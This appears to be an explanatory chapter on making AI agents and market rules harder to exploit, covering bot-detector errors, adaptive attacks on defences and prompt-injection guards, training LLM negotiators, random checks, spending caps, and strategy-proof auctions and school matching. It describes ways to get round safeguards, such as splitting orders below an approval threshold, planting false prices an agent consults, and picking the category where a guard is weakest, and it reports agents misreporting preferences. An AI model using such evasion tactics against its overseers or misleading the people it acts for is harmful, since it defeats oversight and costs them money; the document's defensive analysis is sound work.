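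A bot detector also fails when it removes real people's speech, and even one with good scores can do this often. Suppose a platform has a million accounts, of which 5 per cent are bots. If its detector catches 90 per cent of the bots and wrongly flags 3 per cent of the people, the platform removes 45,000 bots and 28,500 people, so nearly four in ten removals are mistakes. If the detector was trained on labels that treat one party's supporters as more bot-like, most of those 28,500 people could belong to that party.

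An adversary can cause these mistakes deliberately. A campaign could report its opponents as bots, or have its own bots copy their slogans so that a group detector flags both. A stricter detector would reduce the number of ordinary bots but make this attack easier. A company can decide how strict a detector should be by comparing how much money it would lose under each setting, but rival parties are unlikely to agree on how many undetected bots are as bad as one silenced voter.

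## Attempts to make systems harder to exploit

A bot detector retrained on last month's bots can catch nearly all of them and still miss the ones their operators build next. Security researchers therefore judge a defence by how well it works against an opponent who knows how it works and can adapt to it. A defence tested only against older attacks "establishes nothing", according to *TriShieldRAG* (2026), a study of layered defences for AI systems that look up documents before answering.

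*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) is the usual reference for the rule that defences should be tested against attacks designed for them. Tramèr and colleagues examined thirteen published defences for neural networks that classify data. Almost all the designers had already tried attacks aimed at their own defence, which was very rare in 2017. Tramèr and colleagues still got past all thirteen using only known techniques. Designers had often borrowed an attack that beat an earlier defence without adapting it to their own.

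No single attack would have worked on all thirteen defences, so Tramèr and colleagues argue that nobody can fully automate such tests. If they are right, an automated search like the one Wang and colleagues used in the bargaining games will miss some weaknesses that a person studying a particular model would find. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found that defences for language models gave far less protection against adaptive attackers than their results on fixed tests suggested.

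A test also has to specify what the attacker knows and can do. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026), the adaptive attacker knows a defence's instructions and decision rules but can't see the model's weights, and has up to ten rounds to refine an attack. A company testing its purchasing agent could specify similar details for suppliers who might try to exploit it.

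Even a weak attacker can provide useful evidence if the defence fails. *TriShieldRAG* tested its defence against an adaptive attacker that the paper describes as minimal, and the defence still did considerably worse than its results on fixed attacks suggested.

Defences can also become less effective over time. *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) points out that an attacker learns from every failed attempt, while a typical defence stays the same. Developers can keep retraining the defence, but in the 2004 experiment, the spam filter and the spammer adapted to each other in turn and never reached a stable state.

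A defence can also harm people who aren't attacking the system. For example, an agent that refuses every offer avoids losing money on bad deals but can't buy anything. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) notes that adversarial training has worked fairly well in tests. But it makes models less accurate on ordinary inputs and doesn't protect against other kinds of attack.

### Training negotiators on outcomes

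If preference training makes negotiators too agreeable, developers could give them feedback on the deals they reach instead of on their wording. Oh, Aghazada and colleagues (2026), in *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators*, asked 180 people to compare pairs of negotiations, then fitted a score to their choices:

score = 1.01 × CS + 0.88 × NP + 1.10 × AR.

CS is the buyer's share of the surplus, NP is how far the price fell from the seller's first offer towards the seller's cost, and AR is how closely the product matches what the buyer wanted. Suppose a buyer would pay $500 for a camera that cost the seller $400, and the seller first asks for $550. If the buyer gets exactly that camera for $450, CS is 0.5, NP is 0.67 and AR is 1, for a score of 2.20.

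The researchers told buyers about the score so that they would estimate the seller's cost and work out what each price was worth to them. Separately, they trained the small model gpt-oss-20b on negotiations that people had preferred. This training still relied on human ratings, but of whole negotiations rather than single answers.

When several products were on offer, gpt-oss-20b originally reached a deal in 65 per cent of negotiations. The share rose to 87 per cent with the new instructions and 93 per cent with the training. When there was only one product, the share was about 90 per cent in all three cases.

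This is weak evidence that the buyer became harder to exploit. A buyer who accepts any price also closes most deals, and most of the score comes from getting the right product, so a buyer who paid the full $500 for the camera would still score 1.40. The sellers were also fixed models that nobody had optimised against the buyer.

*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) describes training two small Qwen3 models in two stages. The models first imitated transcripts of DeepSeek-R1 bargaining with itself, then practised against GPT-4.1 and received rewards based on the results. The table shows how they did against o3-mini, which was not used in training.

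| Measure | Before training | After imitation | After rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model's share of the surplus as buyer | 11.2% | 36.1% | 11.6% |
| Larger model's success in closing possible deals as seller | 94.5% | 41.0% | 95.5% |
| Smaller model's rate of agreeing to a sale when no price could suit both sides | 4.0% | 0.25% | 6.5% |

Imitation training made the models hold out for better terms, but the larger model then failed to close most of the deals that would have benefited both sides, completing 49 per cent of them against GPT-4.1. Its share of the surplus in completed deals was at most 68 per cent in any price range, so it kept no more than about a third of the available surplus, compared with 38 per cent before training. Honest buyers also lost their share whenever a deal failed.

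Practice with rewards restored the deals and erased the gains. The smaller model also went back to agreeing to sales that made no sense, ending at 6.5 per cent of 400 negotiations. The increase over the original 4 per cent could be chance, but the increase over 0.25 per cent could not.

A negotiator can hold out without losing this many deals. In a separate tournament of 15,000 negotiations among five larger models, o3 took the largest share of the surplus as both buyer and seller, but still closed at least 95 per cent of possible deals in each role. As a seller, it opened at about three times its cost and then made large concessions. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the buyer that conceded fastest, got the smallest share and closed the fewest deals.

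### Wise refusals and bad acceptances

Bergemann and colleagues attribute the problem to the reward. The model received its share of the surplus, between 0 and 1, for a profitable deal, but it received 0 both for walking away and for accepting a deal at a loss. Other parts of the reward covered well-formed commands and consistent offers, so they didn't distinguish refusing a bad deal from accepting one either.

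Suppose that 65 of every 100 negotiations allow a profitable deal, which earns the model 0.4 on average, and that a bad deal earns 0. A model that accepts everything earns 26 in total. A model that refuses the 35 bad deals also earns 26 if it never makes a mistake, but only 24 if it wrongly refuses five good deals. Training will therefore favour the model that accepts everything. If each bad deal earned −1, that model would earn −9, while the one that wrongly refused five good deals would still earn 24. Liu, Chen and colleagues already included such a penalty in their buyer's reward, for going over its budget.

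### Practising against more than one opponent

A single unchanging opponent makes training easier, because the same behaviour keeps earning the same reward. Bergemann and colleagues also wanted to avoid training two models together, since they might develop strange habits that work only on each other.

A model trained against a single opponent may learn that opponent's particular weaknesses. In the tournament, when o3 was the buyer and no profitable deal was possible, GPT-4.1 still agreed to sell at a loss in 11.5 per cent of negotiations. A buyer trained only against GPT-4.1 might learn to wait for mistakes that other sellers don't make, and it would get no practice against tricks that GPT-4.1 never tries.

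Some evidence suggests that training against a more varied set of opponents helps. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (2026) describes a tournament in which a negotiator trained on isolated negotiations found far fewer trading partners once rival agents competed for the same scarce demand. Training the same design against rivals prevented this drop, but that version failed because its input values in the tournament did not match those it had seen in training.

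The rivals in this tournament competed for business but did not study the negotiator to exploit it. A harder training population would include opponents like those that Wang and colleagues found by searching for profit. The tester would then need to search for a new opponent after training, because KataGo learned to beat its earlier adversaries but still lost to new ones. Neither Bergemann and colleagues nor Liu, Chen and colleagues ran this search after training.

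### Unpredictability

In the betting game, the bettor had nothing to gain from bluffing against a player who called at random half the time. Randomness works there because the bettor has to commit money before learning whether the player will call.

Random checks on suppliers can work the same way. Suppose a supplier can add $500 to an invoice, but loses $4,500 of future business if the company checks the invoice and catches it. If the company checks a random share p of invoices, padding one earns the supplier 500 − 5,000p dollars on average, so padding loses money once the company checks more than one invoice in ten. If the company instead checks every invoice above $1,000, the supplier can safely pad invoices up to that amount.

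Randomness is much less useful when an adversary can retry without penalty. If a buyer's random rule accepts an inflated price 10 per cent of the time, a seller who can ask ten times has a 65 per cent chance of getting it at least once. The buyer could prevent this by making one random choice per supplier and keeping to it.

An opponent can also learn the average behaviour of a randomised system. Tramèr and colleagues describe a standard technique for attacking classifiers that include random steps, in which the attacker runs the calculation many times and uses the average to guide the attack. A seller could similarly record how often each price is accepted over many orders.

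A buyer that refuses a random tenth of good offers to hide its limit also hurts honest suppliers. The buyer loses about a tenth of its own surplus, and the suppliers it refuses lose their gains from those sales.

Randomness is hardest to defend when people are entitled to an explanation. If a bank approves one of two identical applicants at random, it can't give the rejected applicant a reason based on her finances. In a public benefits system, a rejected applicant might appeal, and the official hearing the appeal would have no standard for deciding whether the random refusal was a mistake. But when a precise rule is published, dishonest applicants know exactly what to fake, as in the loan example.

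A reasonable compromise is to check applications at random but decide them all by the same criteria. The bank can publish those criteria and the share of applications it checks without revealing which ones it will choose. An honest applicant who is checked loses some time but still gets the loan. The bank should also record each random selection, so that an auditor can confirm that staff did not pick people for other reasons.

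### Limits outside the model

In a simulation by Bergemann and colleagues, the two sides could exchange messages, but only formal offers and acceptances were binding. A company that set up its purchasing agent this way could use ordinary software to block any offer above the agent's limit.

An opponent can adapt to such limits. If a company requires human approval for orders of $500 or more, a supplier who discovers this can split an $1,800 order into four orders of $450. A monthly cap for each supplier would stop the splitting, unless the supplier opened accounts under several names.

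Verifying identities closes that gap and would also have stopped the office customers who ordered cheap MacBooks under a copied Slack profile. But identity checks don't show whether a genuine supplier is telling the truth, and they can exclude small or new suppliers who lack the right documents.

Required checks help protect agents from false claims. For example, an agent might have to get quotes from two other suppliers before paying more because of a claimed shortage. A similar rule improved the quotes in Anthropic's office shop. A determined supplier could still plant a false price on a website that the agent consults, so the company using the agent has to choose sources that the supplier doesn't control.

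Human approval is the most flexible protection and probably the most expensive. If a company places 1,000 orders a month and each review takes five minutes, reviewing everything takes 83 hours. Reviewing only the largest tenth takes about eight hours but leaves 900 orders unchecked. If those orders average $200 and suppliers overcharge by 5 per cent, the company loses $9,000 a month even though no single order looks suspicious. A supplier can also fool the reviewer, especially if the reviewer's only information comes from an agent the supplier has already misled.

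Developers can also put a second program around the model to detect harmful behaviour. *Defense-as-Skill* (2026) tested SkillSonar, a guard for AI agents that use add-on skills. After finishing the guard, the researchers reran their attack procedure with the same number of attempts and three rounds of refinement, so that the attacks could adapt to it.

The guard reduced successful attacks in all six categories, but unevenly. The success rate fell from 43.3 to 8.3 per cent for attacks on privacy and data, but only from 53.3 to 43.3 per cent for those on specification integrity. An attacker who could choose among the categories would pick the one where the guard is weakest, so an average over all six would make the guard look safer than it is. Three rounds is also a small effort compared with what a supplier could put in over a year of orders.

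A spending cap is easier to verify than a guard that has to recognise harmful behaviour, because the cap only compares two numbers. An attacker can keep looking for harmful behaviour that the guard doesn't recognise.

### Rules that make lying pointless

Sometimes the designer of a market can remove the reason to manipulate it. A strategy-proof mechanism is a set of rules under which nobody can get a better result by lying about what they want, whatever others do.

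The second-price auction is the standard example. Each bidder submits one secret bid, and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. The table shows what a bidder gains if the item is worth 30 to them.

| Rival's bid | Bidding 15 | Bidding 30 | Bidding 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 20 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 35 | 0 | 0 | −5 |

A bid of 30 is never worse than any other bid, because the bid decides only whether the bidder wins, and the rival's bid sets the price. Bidding less risks missing a profitable purchase, and bidding more risks making an unprofitable one.

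In the auction that Wang and colleagues tested, the target would have gained nothing by bidding its true value of 30, so it had to guess what its opponent would do, and the opponent could mislead it. Under second-price rules, the target could have ignored the opponent's statements about its plans and bid 30. The opponent, who also valued the item at 30, could have won only by paying at least 30.

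This protection covers lies about what a bidder wants or plans to do. It wouldn't stop an opponent from posing as an official and inventing a rule, as happened in those games. Software could prevent that by submitting the buyer's true value without showing the model any messages. Two bidders can also agree that one of them will bid low, and a dishonest auctioneer who sees bids of 30 and 20 can add a fake bid of 29, raising the winner's price from 20 to 29.

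A negotiation between one buyer and one seller is harder to fix. Bergemann and colleagues cite a 1983 result by the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite, who showed that when each side's price limit is private, no rule can simultaneously make honesty each side's best strategy, leave neither side worse off, work without outside money and complete every worthwhile deal.

A platform could, for example, fix the price of a bag of rice at $1.75 and let the buyer and the seller only accept or refuse. Neither could gain by lying about what the rice is worth to them. But if the seller needs $2.00 and the buyer would pay $2.50, they can't trade, and 50 cents of surplus is lost.

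### Matching agents to jobs and school places

Schools, nurseries and some employers fill places by asking applicants to rank their choices. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026) tested whether language models would submit honest rankings on behalf of applicants. Five agents, based on either GPT-5.2 or Gemini 2.5 Flash, competed for five places. Each agent knew everyone's preferences, which made a profitable lie as easy as possible to find.

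Under the Boston mechanism, which the city once used for its schools, each school permanently accepts applicants who rank it first before considering anyone else. An applicant who puts a popular school first and fails to get in may find that their second choice is already full, so they can do better by ranking the second choice first. Agents often misreported their preferences in this way, and those who did often got a better place.

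Deferred acceptance, a method of assigning applicants to schools, makes each acceptance provisional. A school holds its best applicant so far but drops that applicant if a better one applies later. Someone rejected by a popular school can still displace a weaker applicant elsewhere, so ranking the popular school first doesn't hurt their chances at other schools. The method is strategy-proof for applicants, meaning they can't gain by misreporting their preferences.

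The table compares the agents with people in earlier experiments.

| Rule | Strategy-proof for applicants | Honest agents | Honest people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deferred acceptance | Yes | 95% | About 55% |
| Efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance | No | 87% | About 70% |
| Choosing in random order | Yes | 99–100% | 40–60% |

The comparison for choosing in random order is rough because the people had different instructions. Choosing in random order is also an example of randomness that is easy to explain. Everyone has an equal chance of choosing early, and each person takes the best place left.

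Strategy-proof rules, under which honesty is the best strategy, did not always make agents honest. Under a more complicated strategy-proof rule based on trading places, Gemini's agents were honest only about 70 to 90 per cent of the time. GPT's agents lied more when the instructions described jobs rather than schools or nurseries, although the rules were the same. An agent has to recognise that honesty is its best strategy, and in some of their reasoning the models named the mechanism and its best strategy without any hint in the instructions. Their training data probably included descriptions of these well-known rules, so they might do worse under an unfamiliar one.

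The rules also produced stable matches more often than free negotiation did. Hoshino and colleagues counted a result as stable if nobody preferred to stay unmatched and no applicant and school would both rather have each other than the match they got. Deferred acceptance produced stable results in at least 86 per cent of trials under every condition. When agents negotiated in randomly assigned pairs, they reached stable results in at most 60 per cent of trials under any condition.

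The experiment shows how agents respond to incentives, but not how they would respond to someone lying to persuade them, because nobody tried to talk an agent out of its honest ranking. Deferred acceptance also protects only the applicants. A school or employer may still gain by misstating its preferences, because no rule that guarantees stable matches can make honesty the best strategy for both sides.

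This protection also leaves some honest applicants worse off. When New York City used deferred acceptance, about 5 per cent of students could have had a school they ranked higher. The efficiency-adjusted version can give students such places, but it also gives some applicants a reason to lie, and the agents were honest less often when it was used.
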